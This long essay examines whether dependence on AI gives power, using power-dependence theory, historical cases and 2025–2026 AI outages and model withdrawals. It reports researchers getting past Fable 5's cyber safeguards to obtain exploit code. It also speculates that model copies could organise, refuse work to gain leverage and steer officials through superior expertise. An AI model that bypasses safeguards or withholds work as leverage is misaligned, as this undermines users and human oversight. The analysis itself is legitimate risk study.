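Software can be copied almost instantly, so after an ordinary breakdown, engineers could restore an AI model far sooner than they could replace a power transformer or farmers could replace a failed potato crop. But identical copies share the same weaknesses, as the Lumper potatoes did. A faulty update could reach every copy of a model on the same day, whereas blight took months to spread across Ireland.

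## Whether being indispensable gives power

Many fears about dependence on AI are based on the assumption that whoever supplies something people cannot do without can tell them what to do. Some social scientists have built a theory of power on that assumption. Russia cut off Germany's gas in 2022, yet Germany kept arming Ukraine. The cutoff might have worked better if Germany had been unable to find other gas, but many people who were indispensable have had no power.

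### Power as the other side's dependence

Richard Emerson, the sociologist whose account of power underlies resource dependence theory, treated power as a feature of a relationship, so that nobody is powerful in general, only over somebody. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance by B that A could overcome, and set it equal to B's dependence on A:

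P(A over B) = D(B on A)

B depends more on A when B wants what A supplies more strongly and has fewer alternatives. Emerson left it to experiments to establish exactly how these two factors combine.

Dependence is usually mutual, so A's advantage over B is how much more B depends on A than A depends on B. Suppose one company sells triage software to 500 hospitals of equal size. A hospital would have to close its emergency department if it lost the software, but the company would lose only 0.2% of its sales if that hospital left. The company can therefore raise its prices or change its terms, and the hospital can do little about it.

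Emerson thought such unequal relationships were unstable, because the stronger side tends to use its advantage and the weaker side tries to reduce it. The hospital could take in fewer patients and so need the software less. It could train nurses or find another supplier. It could make itself a more valuable customer, perhaps by letting the company benefit from its reputation. Or all 500 hospitals could bargain together, so that the company risked losing all its sales. Emerson saw the growth of organised labour as an example of this last method.

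The economist Albert Hirschman had already applied similar reasoning to countries in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). He argued that a state gains influence by arranging its trade so that an interruption would hurt its partner more. In the late 1930s, for example, Nazi Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's trade, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's, so only Bulgaria had much to fear if either country stopped trading.

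A more recent case suggests that such leverage can work. In October 2025 China, which refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, announced broad controls on their export. Within weeks China suspended the new controls for a year, and the United States cut a tariff and suspended an export rule of its own. The two countries were bargaining over other matters too, so rare earths may not explain the whole result. China's leverage may have been stronger than Russia's because new mines and refineries take years to build, whereas Germany replaced Russian gas in months.

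### Weber's objection

Decades before Emerson wrote, the German sociologist Max Weber denied that being indispensable determines how much power a group has. In *Economy and Society*, which appeared after his death in 1920, he agreed that modern states could not do without their officials, since there would be chaos if they stopped work and untrained replacements could hardly cope. But if being indispensable were decisive, he argued, enslaved people should have held power wherever an economy ran on their labour and free people despised work.

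Weber did think that officials were usually very powerful, but mainly because they knew more than the rulers they served. He compared a ruler among trained officials to a "dilettante facing the expert", and noted that officials protect this advantage through secrecy. When Frederick the Great of Prussia issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom, his officials ignored them.

Weber also saw that indispensable officials can be easy to take over. An invading army and the residents of the occupied country both need the country's administration to keep working, so the invaders can replace the top officials and keep the rest. An AI system that ran a power grid might similarly keep working for anyone who gained control of it. Its indispensability would then give power to whoever gave it orders.

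Emerson's theory can partly account for slavery. A planter depended on enslaved workers as a group but could replace any one of them, while each of them depended on the planter for food and safety. Emerson similarly suggested that a baseball team may value its pitcher above its centre fielder because good pitchers are harder to find, whether or not they contribute more. But if a wish to avoid being whipped counts as dependence, the theory nearly reduces to the claim that people obey those who can hurt them. It would then no longer show that supplying something essential gives power.

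The Black Death, which killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people after 1347, is a rough test because it made surviving workers much harder to replace. Emerson's theory implies that they should have gained power. In England they did. Wages rose despite laws to hold them down, and serfdom gradually disappeared. But in much of eastern Europe, lords eventually bound peasants more tightly to the land, so scarcity alone cannot explain the results. The historian Robert Brenner argued in 1976 that western peasants did better largely because their villages were better organised. Other historians put more weight on towns or the grain trade.

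### The kings who kept their title

The Merovingian dynasty ruled the Franks, in what is now France and western Germany, from the fifth century to 751. In its last decades, the mayor of the palace, the chief officer of the court, was the real ruler. Einhard, in *The Life of Charlemagne*, describes a king who sat on the throne and gave foreign ambassadors answers that others had prepared for him. The king owned one country estate and lived mostly on an allowance from the mayor.

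Einhard was a courtier of the family that replaced these kings, so he had good reason to make them look useless. The order of events suggests that the mayors needed the kings for something. In the seventh century a mayor called Grimoald put his son on the throne, and rivals killed him. Charles Martel, a later mayor, was much stronger. According to the foreword to an English edition of Einhard, he seized church lands and used them to support heavily armed cavalry. When the king died in 737, Charles left the throne empty and ruled alone until he died in 741.

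Charles Martel's sons Pippin and Carloman nevertheless made another Merovingian, Childeric III, king in 743. *Pippin King of the Franks* suggests that they may have wanted a better claim to the obedience of Aquitaine and Bavaria. Childeric commanded nobody, but people who would not obey a mayor might obey one who acted in a king's name. In Emerson's terms, the brothers still depended on the king because they had no other source of legitimacy.

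The Medieval Sourcebook's *Annals of Lorsch* relates that in 749 Pippin sent a bishop and a chaplain to ask Pope Zacharias about kings who had the title but no authority. The pope replied that whoever had the power should be called king. In 751 Pippin became king at Soissons, replacing Childeric, who had his head shaved and was sent to a monastery.

This account may also be propaganda. *The Illusion of Royal Power in the Carolingian Annals* questions whether the pope played any part in the events of 751, but not whether Pippin became king. If the pope played no part, Pippin needed outside approval less than the annals suggest.

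The Merovingian kings held the highest legal authority until a mayor of the palace deposed the last of them, but by then it had long been useless to them. People who keep the formal right to overrule a machine but cannot run things without it are in a similar position. The comparison is incomplete, because the mayors had soldiers and estates as well as experience of government. A clerk who handled all the king's letters might have been just as hard to replace, but without soldiers or estates he could not have taken the throne.

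### The soldiers who took Egypt

Al-Salih Ayyub, who became sultan of Egypt in 1240, bought many enslaved young men, mostly Kipchak Turks from the steppe north of the Black Sea, and had them trained as cavalry. These soldiers were called mamluks, from an Arabic word for something owned. Their masters usually freed them after training. They had no relatives in Egypt and no position except the one the sultan gave them, so they should have been loyal.

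In 1249 King Louis IX of France invaded Egypt, and al-Salih died that November. His widow, Shajar al-Durr, who had once been enslaved herself, helped hold the government together while a mamluk commander fetched the heir, Turanshah, from what is now south-eastern Turkey. In February 1250 the mamluks helped defeat the French at al-Mansura, and by April Louis was a prisoner.

Turanshah now needed the mamluks less, and he began to give important posts to his own followers. On 2 May 1250 the mamluks killed him. They made Shajar al-Durr sultan, and three months later replaced her with one of their commanders, Aybak. For a time they also recognised a child of the old dynasty as sultan, as Pippin had once kept a Merovingian king on the throne. Then they defeated an army from the dynasty's Syrian branch, and mamluks ruled Egypt until 1517.

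Some historians doubt that al-Salih's own regiment was as united, or as important to these events, as later accounts suggest. The invasion also gave the mamluks an unusual opportunity. Still, Turanshah looked for alternatives, as Emerson expected of a ruler who depended too much on one group. Emerson's theory barely covers the case in which the group kills the ruler before the alternatives are ready, as the mamluks did.

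### What enslaved field workers lacked

Egypt's mamluks and the followers of the Frankish mayors had weapons. They also had officers and a chain of command, so hundreds of men could act on the same day. Slave societies generally tried to keep weapons away from field workers. Planters also forbade gatherings, sent out patrols and sold troublemakers, partly to keep enslaved people from organising.

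The mamluks and the mayors could also survive a refusal. A regiment that stopped obeying could feed itself by seizing a granary. A planter controlled his enslaved workers' food, and if they stopped cutting cane, he could withhold it or have them whipped long before the harvest spoiled. Weber saw the same difference among officials. He thought most could not risk their jobs, because they lived on their salaries and the ruler had plenty of candidates to replace them. Officials with property of their own could risk defying the ruler, and Weber pointed to a group in Prussia who had opposed the monarch over a canal.

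Enslaved field workers took power in the French colony of Saint-Domingue. About half a million people were enslaved there when a revolt began in 1791. The rebels captured weapons, received more from Spain and built an army. After 13 years of war, in which yellow fever killed many of the French troops sent against them, they founded the independent state of Haiti. Their labour had been just as indispensable in 1780, but by the 1790s they also had arms and an organisation, and the French Revolution had divided their rulers.

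Being indispensable still mattered in these cases. Turanshah could not have dismissed his best cavalry during an invasion. A ruler who cannot replace a group has to put up with more from it, and this gives the group time and something to bargain with. Whether it can use them depends on arms, organisation and the means to hold out.

### Leverage held by systems, companies and states

An AI system that runs something essential has few of these advantages at present. It has no weapons unless an army supplies them, and its owner controls its electricity. Engineers can also change the goals of a system that refuses to work by retraining it or restoring an earlier version, which no slave owner could do with a slave. Emerson pointed out that power becomes visible only when somebody makes a demand. Much of the software people might depend on, such as ordinary triage software, has no goals and makes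 no demands.

More capable systems might be in a stronger position. Copies of one model could organise more easily than people can, and OpenAI's agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages in the July 2026 incident that Suleyman describes. A stored model also does not need food, so a system that refused to work could wait far longer than its users. Weber's point about experts applies even if AI systems never refuse to work. Officials who cannot judge an AI system's advice may follow it every time, which would let the system shape their decisions without threatening anybody. Weber noted that rulers tried to avoid this by having experts check one another. AI systems could also check one another, but the check would be weak if they made the same mistakes.

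For now, most of the leverage from dependence on AI belongs to the companies that run the systems. A company can raise its prices, change what a model will do or withdraw it, regardless of any preferences the model might have. It also knows more about its product than the government does. Weber made a similar exception for business when he described the power of officials. He thought firms understood their own affairs better than officials did, because mistakes could ruin a firm, and could hide their secrets better.

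Technology companies do not normally have armies, and they need the state's courts, police and building permits. The English East India Company did have an army, which defeated the Mughal emperor in 1764. The next year he gave the company the right to collect taxes in Bengal. By 1803 its forces were about twice the size of the British army. Britain took over its territories only in 1858, after many of the company's Indian soldiers had rebelled.

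States can overrule companies, which have no army to stop them. In June 2026, for example, the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. But a threat to revoke a licence becomes less credible as dependence grows. If one company's AI ran the power grid, banning it would black out the government's own cities. The government might then do better to take control of the company and keep the system running, as invaders did with the civil service in Weber's account. This would work only if the company's engineers cooperated or the government had enough experts of its own.

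A country that rents its AI from abroad would be in a position more like Bulgaria's. It could not seize data centres in another country, and the supplier might lose little by cutting it off. The country would be harder to threaten if it ran an openly published model on its own computers, although it would probably still have to import the chips.

### How long the machines will need people

Machines still depend on people, as Butler noted in 1863. AI systems need constant electricity, technicians to replace broken parts, and new chips every few years. The most advanced chips come mainly from Taiwan, where factories make them with equipment that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Emerson's theory implies that this dependence should give people a good deal of power over AI systems and the companies that own them.

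How much power being indispensable gives digital minds depends partly on how quickly each side would suffer without the other's help. If people stopped making chips, the existing ones would keep working for years, whereas a hospital that lost its triage system would be in trouble within hours. People could stop digital minds at once by cutting off their electricity, but this threat, like any threat to switch them off, is believable only if people have a fallback.

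People can also be necessary to a system without having any say in it. The mamluks, the soldiers who ruled Egypt for more than two and a half centuries, seldom passed their positions on to their sons and kept up their numbers by importing enslaved boys, many from around the Black Sea. The slave traders could in principle have cut off the supply of soldiers, but each trader wanted to be paid, and the mamluks could buy from others. Chip makers and electricians would likewise have to refuse together to have power over an AI company they distrusted, and they might not, because each would need the money and a competitor would take any order they turned down.

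Mutual dependence would end completely only if machines could mine and refine metals, make chips, build power stations and repair one another. That requires robots as well as software, and nobody knows when it might happen. The number of people with leverage could fall much earlier. Suppose a company's data centres and power plants once needed 50,000 workers and now need 500. The company still depends on people, but it can pay those 500 very well and ignore everyone else.

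### Rulers who no longer need their people

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply this reasoning to whole societies in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays from 2025. The title refers to the "resource curse", the theory that states neglect their citizens when they can live off oil or mineral wealth. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a similar effect on governments and companies. Firms would first stop hiring junior staff, then replace people higher up. Once most income came from AI, the powerful would have little reason to invest in people. Kulveit and colleagues make a related argument about gradual disempowerment, but Drago and Laine concentrate on the incentives of those at the top.

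Suppose a government spends $10,000 a year on a child's schooling for 12 years, or $120,000 in all. If the child later pays $8,000 a year in tax for 40 years, the government gets back $320,000. If AI lowers wages so that the same person pays only $1,000 a year, the government gets back $40,000 and loses $80,000. A government that cared only about revenue would then close the school and spend the money on more chips.

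Few governments care only about revenue, and economists who expect people to keep well-paid work would reject the example's premise. The evidence from oil is also disputed. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and concluded in 2011 that oil and minerals had not made them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil did hinder democracy after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies. If they are right, the effect of such income depends heavily on who receives it. Income from AI goes first to private companies, so a government would have to tax or own them before it could do without taxing its citizens.

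Rulers have also often needed people and still treated them badly. Egypt's peasants fed the mamluks for centuries and had almost no say in how they were governed. A ruler who needs workers has a reason to keep them alive and working, but not necessarily to educate them or let them vote. The curse would therefore remove one protection that was never enough by itself.

People whom a government does not need can still influence it if it fears them. Oman began to export oil in 1967, but its sultan spent so little of the money on his people that the country had only three modern schools in 1970. By then, rebels in the southern province of Dhofar had been fighting for years. The sultan's son, Qaboos, overthrew him that year with British help, offered the rebels an amnesty, and spent oil money on schools, hospitals and roads. His government needed its citizens to stop fighting, even though it still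 did not need their taxes. It defeated the remaining rebels by the mid-1970s with the help of British and Iranian troops.

A government with automated police and soldiers would have less to fear from a rebellion. Drago and Laine want to prevent this partly by spreading AI widely, in forms that make people more productive instead of replacing them, and by strengthening democratic institutions while citizens still have influence. They also want to guard against AI disasters without putting all the technology in a few hands. Wide ownership would make it harder for one company or government to cut everyone off from AI. But a person with a capable AI system at home would still depend on others for chips and electricity, and could do little alone against a state that controlled both.

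## Whether societies keep a fallback

Recent failures of digital services give some idea of whether people will keep a fallback for AI.

### Two failures of ordinary software

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million machines had crashed. Microsoft estimated that these were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but airlines, banks and hospitals relied on many of them. Technicians often could not fix a crashed computer over the internet, so they had to go from machine to machine and delete the bad file by hand. Nearly all the machines were working again within about a week. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion.

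People coped best where the work was simple enough to do on paper. Airline staff in India wrote boarding passes by hand, and family doctors in England went back to paper prescriptions. Delta Air Lines had planes and crews but no practical way to match thousands of them without its scheduling software. It recovered more slowly than its rivals, cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, and estimated the cost at $500 million.

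The cloud computing service Amazon Web Services failed for about 15 hours on 20 October 2025, and most of its customers could only wait for it to recover. Downdetector, a website that collects users' complaints, received more than 17 million reports from over 60 countries. A conflict between two automated processes had erased the address of a database on which many other services relied. The software that should have restored the address failed too, so engineers restored it by hand in under three hours. The rest of the recovery took most of the day, partly because so many servers were trying to reconnect at once and Amazon had no established procedure for that.

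In both cases, engineers could make the repair without the system that had failed. Some of CrowdStrike's customers came close to losing that ability, because they had stored the keys to their encrypted computers on servers that had also crashed.

### Outages of AI services in 2026

AI services have frequent but mostly short outages. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026), the measurement company Ookla counted 51 days of major disruption to leading AI services in the United States in the first quarter of 2026, up from six a year earlier. A day counted as a major disruption if a service received more than ten times its usual number of complaints. Claude had 39 of these days, Google's Gemini seven, Microsoft's Copilot three and ChatGPT two.

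Businesses that build on these services are also exposed to failures in the networks and cloud systems that the services rely on. On 23 July 2026, some users of ChatGPT and OpenAI's developer services had errors for nearly seven hours after network maintenance went wrong at an outside provider. OpenAI (2026) reported that the services had begun to recover when the provider's automatic defences against cyberattacks disrupted the network again.

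On 3 September 2026, several AI suppliers failed on the same morning. *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*, in International Business Times Australia, says the worldwide complaints about ChatGPT were its most in over a year. Claude and Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, were also down, and Gemini had smaller problems. According to *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026), in the Slovenian magazine Monitor, Claude's engineers found the cause within 15 minutes but needed almost three hours to install a fix. The magazine remarked that, surprisingly, the world did not stop. The coding tool Cursor uses models from several companies, which should protect it, but it also had problems because Claude and Grok failed together.

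OpenAI blamed a routing error and SpaceX blamed a computing centre in Memphis for Grok's failure, so the timing may have been a coincidence. If Claude has a major disruption on 39 days out of 90 and ChatGPT on two, as in Ookla's figures, and the disruptions are independent, both will have one on the same day about 0.9 times a quarter (39 × 2 / 90). If each disruption lasts three hours and starts at a random time, about a quarter of these pairs will overlap, or about one a year. A third supplier failing in the same hours would be much rarer, so there may have been a shared cause that nobody has published, but unreliable suppliers will sometimes fail together even without one.

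### Doing without AI for a few days

In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), ten frequent users of AI language models in South Korea, six of them students, gave them up for four working days. They put off some tasks, dropped others and accepted lower quality in others. One stopped polishing emails to a professor, and another worked overtime. Several had avoided asking people for help because they feared being a nuisance, and two of those who now asked found people more helpful than the AI. One student, who had never done a coding assignment without ChatGPT, would have refused to take part if one had been due.

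The participants knew they would have AI again after four days, so it was sensible to postpone work. A nurse with a full waiting room could not have done so, nor could anyone who had lost AI indefinitely.

A longer interruption came in 2023, when an order from Italy's data protection authority led OpenAI to block ChatGPT there for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on the website GitHub fell by around half on the first two working days and then recovered. More Italians also began to use tools that bypass such blocks. *Beyond Code* (2025) argues that a sudden loss of access is better evidence of a technology's effects than gradual adoption, because it affects everyone at once, whatever their skill or motivation. But ChatGPT was only four months old at the time, so Italian programmers had had little time to become dependent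 on it.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government forced the withdrawal of two working AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 went only to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. Amazon researchers then found a way to get past some of Fable 5's safeguards by prompting it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one.

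On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own staff, from using two of its models. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, feared that military intelligence services in China or Russia might use them, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding and said the company's other models were still available.

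Two weeks later, the department let selected organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again (Mondaq, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, slightly less useful than before. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a new filter blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also sends more harmless coding requests to an older model, Opus 4.8.

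For most users the fallback was a slightly weaker model. They could use Opus 4.8 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Fable 5 had beaten on every major benchmark, according to *Fable 5 vs GPT 5.5* (Constantin, 2026). Opus cost half as much as Fable 5. But Zvi Mowshowitz missed Fable 5 after three days' use, writing in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, "The world was briefly smarter, and now it is again stupider."

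More than 100 security specialists signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order. They argued that defenders need advanced AI to find flaws before attackers do, according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. They also called such models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at this work, and listed others that could do it. If they were right about the alternatives, defenders probably lost some speed and convenience but kept most of their capability.

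The episode was a mild test because Fable 5 had been out for only three days. TechTarget's *Anthropic models' foreign national ban exposes AI dependency risks* describes the immediate impact as limited for that reason. Sharma (2026), in *Before enabling embedded AI, Indian enterprises need vendor model disclosure*, warns against reading the episode as proof that companies already depended on the model. A company that had spent two years building its products around Fable 5 and training its staff to use it would have had far more to undo.

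### How replaceable suppliers are

Events after Fable 5's return suggest that it had close substitutes. Anthropic had planned to remove it from its subscriptions and charge for each use. In *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, Willison (2026) takes the view that competition from OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol had made that plan untenable by mid-July. Ramp's data on 70,000 US companies also support this. Fable 5's share of their spending on Anthropic's tools levelled off at 11% because companies saved it for the hardest tasks and used cheaper models for routine work, according to the Ukrainian news report *Користувачі масово відмовляються від найкращих продуктів Anthropic на користь дешевих аналогів* (24 Kanal).

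One company can switch to another supplier of digital minds much more easily than all companies can at once. Suppose three suppliers serve 50%, 30% and 20% of the market, and each runs its data centres at 80% of capacity. If the largest fails, the other two together have room for only another 12.5% of the market, so three-quarters of the failed supplier's customers cannot switch. Even a hospital that has tested a second supplier may find no room there, because everyone else has the same plan.

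A legal order can also affect several suppliers. While Fable 5 was offline, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners after talks with the US government, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. Anthropic tested eight other models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could write the same exploit code as Fable 5. This result supports Anthropic's complaint that the order was unfair, but it also suggests that a good reason to withdraw one model may apply to its best substitutes, since those are the models most like it.

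Different models tend to make the same mistakes, which also limits how well one can replace another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. A second model therefore protects well against an outage but much less well against a fault in the first model's judgement.

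Banks' suppliers are already fairly concentrated. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the top three cloud providers accounted for 73% of all the cloud providers that firms named, and the top three model providers accounted for 44% of the model providers. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that a disruption at one of a few AI providers could endanger the whole financial system if firms could not switch quickly. Much of this concentration is hidden. Sharma points out that a company may buy software with AI inside it and never learn whose model it uses, so two products from different sellers may rely on the same model and fail together.

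The infrastructure that AI models run on has even fewer alternatives than the models themselves. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had more than 60% of the world market for cloud infrastructure in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group. They and their rivals all need advanced chips, so switching from one AI model to another would not help in a chip shortage.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the most promising fallback. According to the security specialists' letter, the Chinese ones are only months behind the best American models, a gap that would hardly matter for triage or for balancing a power grid. Once a hospital has the files and the computers to run them, neither the developer nor a foreign government can easily take them away. But the hospital's own government could forbid their use, and the models won't help during an outage unless someone has already connected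 them to the patient records and tested them.

### Why firms keep too little in reserve

A firm that keeps a fallback pays all of the cost but receives only part of the benefit. Suppose a hospital could keep enough trained triage nurses in reserve for $400,000 a year, and its AI system has a 2% chance each year of being unavailable for several weeks. Without the nurses, such an outage would cost the hospital $10 million in lost income and compensation payments, and patients and neighbouring hospitals would suffer another $40 million of harm.

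| | Expected benefit of the reserve each year | Cost each year | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the hospital | 2% × $10 million = $200,000 | $400,000 | $200,000 loss |
| For everyone together | 2% × $50 million = $1,000,000 | $400,000 | $600,000 gain |

The reserve is worth two and a half times its cost, but the hospital is better off without it. A manager who stays for three years has a 94% chance of leaving before the nurses are needed. The hospital may also expect the government to step in, particularly if many hospitals use the same system and it could fail at all of them on the same day. A subsidy of a little over $200,000 a year would change the hospital's decision, as would a law making it pay for the harm to others.

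Governments sometimes pay for expensive reserves. Since the oil crisis of the 1970s, net oil importers in the International Energy Agency have had to hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports. They agreed to this only after an embargo had hurt them. Oil also stores well, whereas a reserve of skilled people costs money every year, and the people lose their skills without practice.

### What the remedies cost and cover

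Most advice after the June withdrawal was about adding suppliers. *「生成AIは大手なら安心」とは限らない？* (Ishikawa, 2026) reports that the research firm Forrester recommended software that can send work to different models, fallback models tested in advance, and a list of every product with a hidden model inside it. Forrester added that moving from an American to a foreign supplier only subjects the customer to another government's decisions. IT Brew's *Should companies plan to switch AI models?* describes a broader mix of leading, older and open-weight models, some run on a company's own computers.

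Companies have some reason to use several models even if no rule requires it. An executive quoted by TechTarget said companies were already combining models, mainly to control costs. This also gives them some protection from an outage at little extra cost. Controlling costs gives them no reason to keep people who can work without any model, and those people are the only fallback that covers every kind of withdrawal.

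| Remedy | Main cost | Works against | Does not work against |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second AI supplier | Connecting and testing it | An outage or price rise at one company | Shared faults, orders that cover all suppliers, overloaded rivals |
| An open-weight model on site | Computers and technical staff | A supplier or foreign government cutting off access | Power cuts, chip shortages, a domestic ban |
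| Continuity rules for banks | Planning, tests and supervision | Disruptions that end within hours or days | A long loss of AI everywhere |
| Regular practice by hand | Working time or simulator time | Sudden failures in tasks one person can do | Work too large or too fast for people |
| A staffed manual mode | Salaries and older equipment | Any withdrawal | Demand beyond what the staff can handle |

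#### Manual flying

In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration advised airlines to let pilots fly by hand whenever conditions allowed. This adds little expense because pilots practice on flights that would happen anyway. But the advice was voluntary, and three years later the US Transportation Department's inspector general found that the agency could not determine how often airline pilots flew by hand. Without that information, a regulator cannot know whether pilots are still able to take over when automation fails.

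Pilots also have a strong personal reason to stay competent, since they are on board. An office worker or a grid engineer who loses a skill faces no such danger. Firms could make workers use their skills by switching systems off on purpose, and the simulated breakdowns of Park and colleagues suggest that this might preserve ability. Netflix has long used a program that randomly shuts down its own servers during working hours, so that its engineers must build a service that survives such failures. A hospital could similarly test its nurses by having them work without the AI's help on a quiet afternoon, while the AI ran in the background in case they made a dangerous mistake.

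#### Continuity rules for banks

British banks must identify their most important services, decide how long customers could tolerate losing each one, and show that they can restore it within that time. They had until March 2025 to comply. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which took effect in January 2025, requires financial firms to plan how they would leave a critical technology supplier. In November 2025, European regulators placed 19 technology companies under direct oversight, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

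The record so far is mixed. Nine of Britain's largest banks and building societies together had at least 803 hours of technology failures in the two years before the deadline, according to figures they gave to a parliamentary committee. When Amazon's cloud failed that October, customers of Lloyds and Halifax had trouble reaching their accounts. The Treasury had been able to place such suppliers under supervision since the start of the year but had not yet chosen any. The rules have at least made banks identify the suppliers they rely on, which most other industries do not have to do.

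A plan for leaving one supplier usually assumes another is available. If a bank lost all access to AI, it would need staff who could check payments and detect fraud themselves. A rule could require a bank to run a small branch or a single service without AI for one day a year and report how many customers it served.

#### Staff who can work by hand

On 23 December 2015, hackers took over the controls of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews restored power within about six hours by driving to the substations and closing the switches by hand. They could do this because the equipment was old enough to have a manual mode and staff still knew how to use it. The companies went on operating parts of the network by hand for months.

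In March 2019, a cyberattack locked computers across the business of the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro. Workers ran production lines by hand from printed instructions. Some retired employees who knew the paper-based methods came back to help, but they might not have been available if the attack had happened twenty years later. Even with this fallback, the attack cost the company around $70 million.

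Manual modes become harder to keep as automated systems take on work that people never did. On a power grid, a few hundred engineers can close switches, but they could not adjust millions of home batteries and solar panels every second. Operators would need to design a simpler service for emergencies, perhaps one that supplies hospitals and water pumps continuously and each neighbourhood for a few hours a day. While building the grid, they would also need to install switches that work without the AI, because it would be too late to add them during a blackout.

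## Whether the loss would be permanent

A society with no fallback could suffer terribly when its machines stopped but still rebuild over the following centuries, in which case the disaster would not count as existential. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* mentions the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument for this distinction, which is that extinction would be much worse than the deaths of 99% of people because it would also prevent every later generation from living.

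If humanity could otherwise last another million years, it would lose 0.5% of that time to a collapse of civilisation that took 5,000 years to reverse, and nearly all of it to a permanent one. People who care mainly about those alive today have less reason to distinguish permanent collapses from temporary ones, because someone who starves in a collapse doesn't benefit if civilisation later recovers.

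Permanent loss is a stricter standard than collapse. In *A Dynamic Collapse Concept for Climate Change*, Steel, Belotti and colleagues define collapse as a pervasive and "difficult-to-reverse" loss of basic functionality, which need not be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that two catastrophes with similar losses could lead to very different futures if only one left people with the knowledge and organisation to rebuild.

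### The case that survivors would rebuild

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that humanity would probably recover even from the deaths of 99% of people. According to a summary by A Happier World, a video channel, the 80 million survivors would be about as many people as were alive in 2500 BC. They would also have machines, buildings and written knowledge, and probably some engineers, chemists and farmers among them. The summary gives the example of Hiroshima, where the atomic bomb killed about 140,000 people in 1945. Some trains were running again within days, and the population recovered within a decade. However, survivors of a worldwide collapse could not get outside help, as Hiroshima could from the rest of Japan.

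The researcher Luisa Rodriguez has examined whether a collapse would kill everyone. She estimates that between 100 and 1,000 people would be enough to repopulate the Earth, and that one to two billion people are subsistence farmers, many of whom could feed themselves without modern industry. Survivors would also live in scattered groups, and all the groups would have to die out. If there are n groups, and each has a probability q of dying out independently of the others, then

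P(extinction) = qⁿ

Rodriguez applies this to eight million survivors, with q at a very pessimistic 99%:

| Size of each group | Number of groups | Chance that all die out |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 800 | about 1 in 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 80 | 45% |
| 1 million | 8 | 92% |

She gives little weight to the last row because she finds it implausible that a group of a million people would have a 99% chance of dying out. The calculation underestimates the risk of extinction if one cause, such as years of cold after a nuclear war, threatens every group at once. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not only when 8,000 to 80,000 people are left.

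In a separate draft from 2019 and 2020, Rodriguez asks whether the survivors' descendants would ever return to an industrial society. Her best guess is that getting from farming to industry would take 10,000 years if history ran again, and her pessimistic guess is 90,000. She thinks leftover tools, books and institutions would make the process 3 to 90 times as fast. That gives roughly 100 to 3,700 years for her best guess and 1,000 to 33,000 for her pessimistic one.

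During that time, a natural disaster might kill everyone. Let T be the average time that recovery takes, and N the average time until nature would cause extinction. If each has the same chance of happening every year, then

P(recovery comes first) = N / (N + T)

This formula reproduces her results. If T is 30,000 years and N is 870,000, a figure based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, the chance of recovery is 97%. If N is 14,000, a deliberately pessimistic figure based on *Homo sapiens* alone, the chance is 32%. But the formula assumes that recovery remains possible for as long as people survive, and anyone who believes the collapse would be permanent would deny that.

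### Reasons to doubt a recovery

Rodriguez calls her draft rough and thinks parts of it are probably wrong. She has since become more pessimistic, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming much harder for hundreds of thousands of years.

Much of her estimated speed-up comes from a guess that surviving institutions and values would make recovery 5 to 10 times as fast. Without that guess, recovery could be anywhere from half as fast as the original process to nine times as fast. But even a recovery that took 20,000 years would have a 98% chance of coming before a natural extinction, if the annual risk of natural extinction is 1 in 870,000. Slow recovery is therefore a weak argument that the loss would be permanent, and sceptics need to identify something that would prevent recovery altogether.

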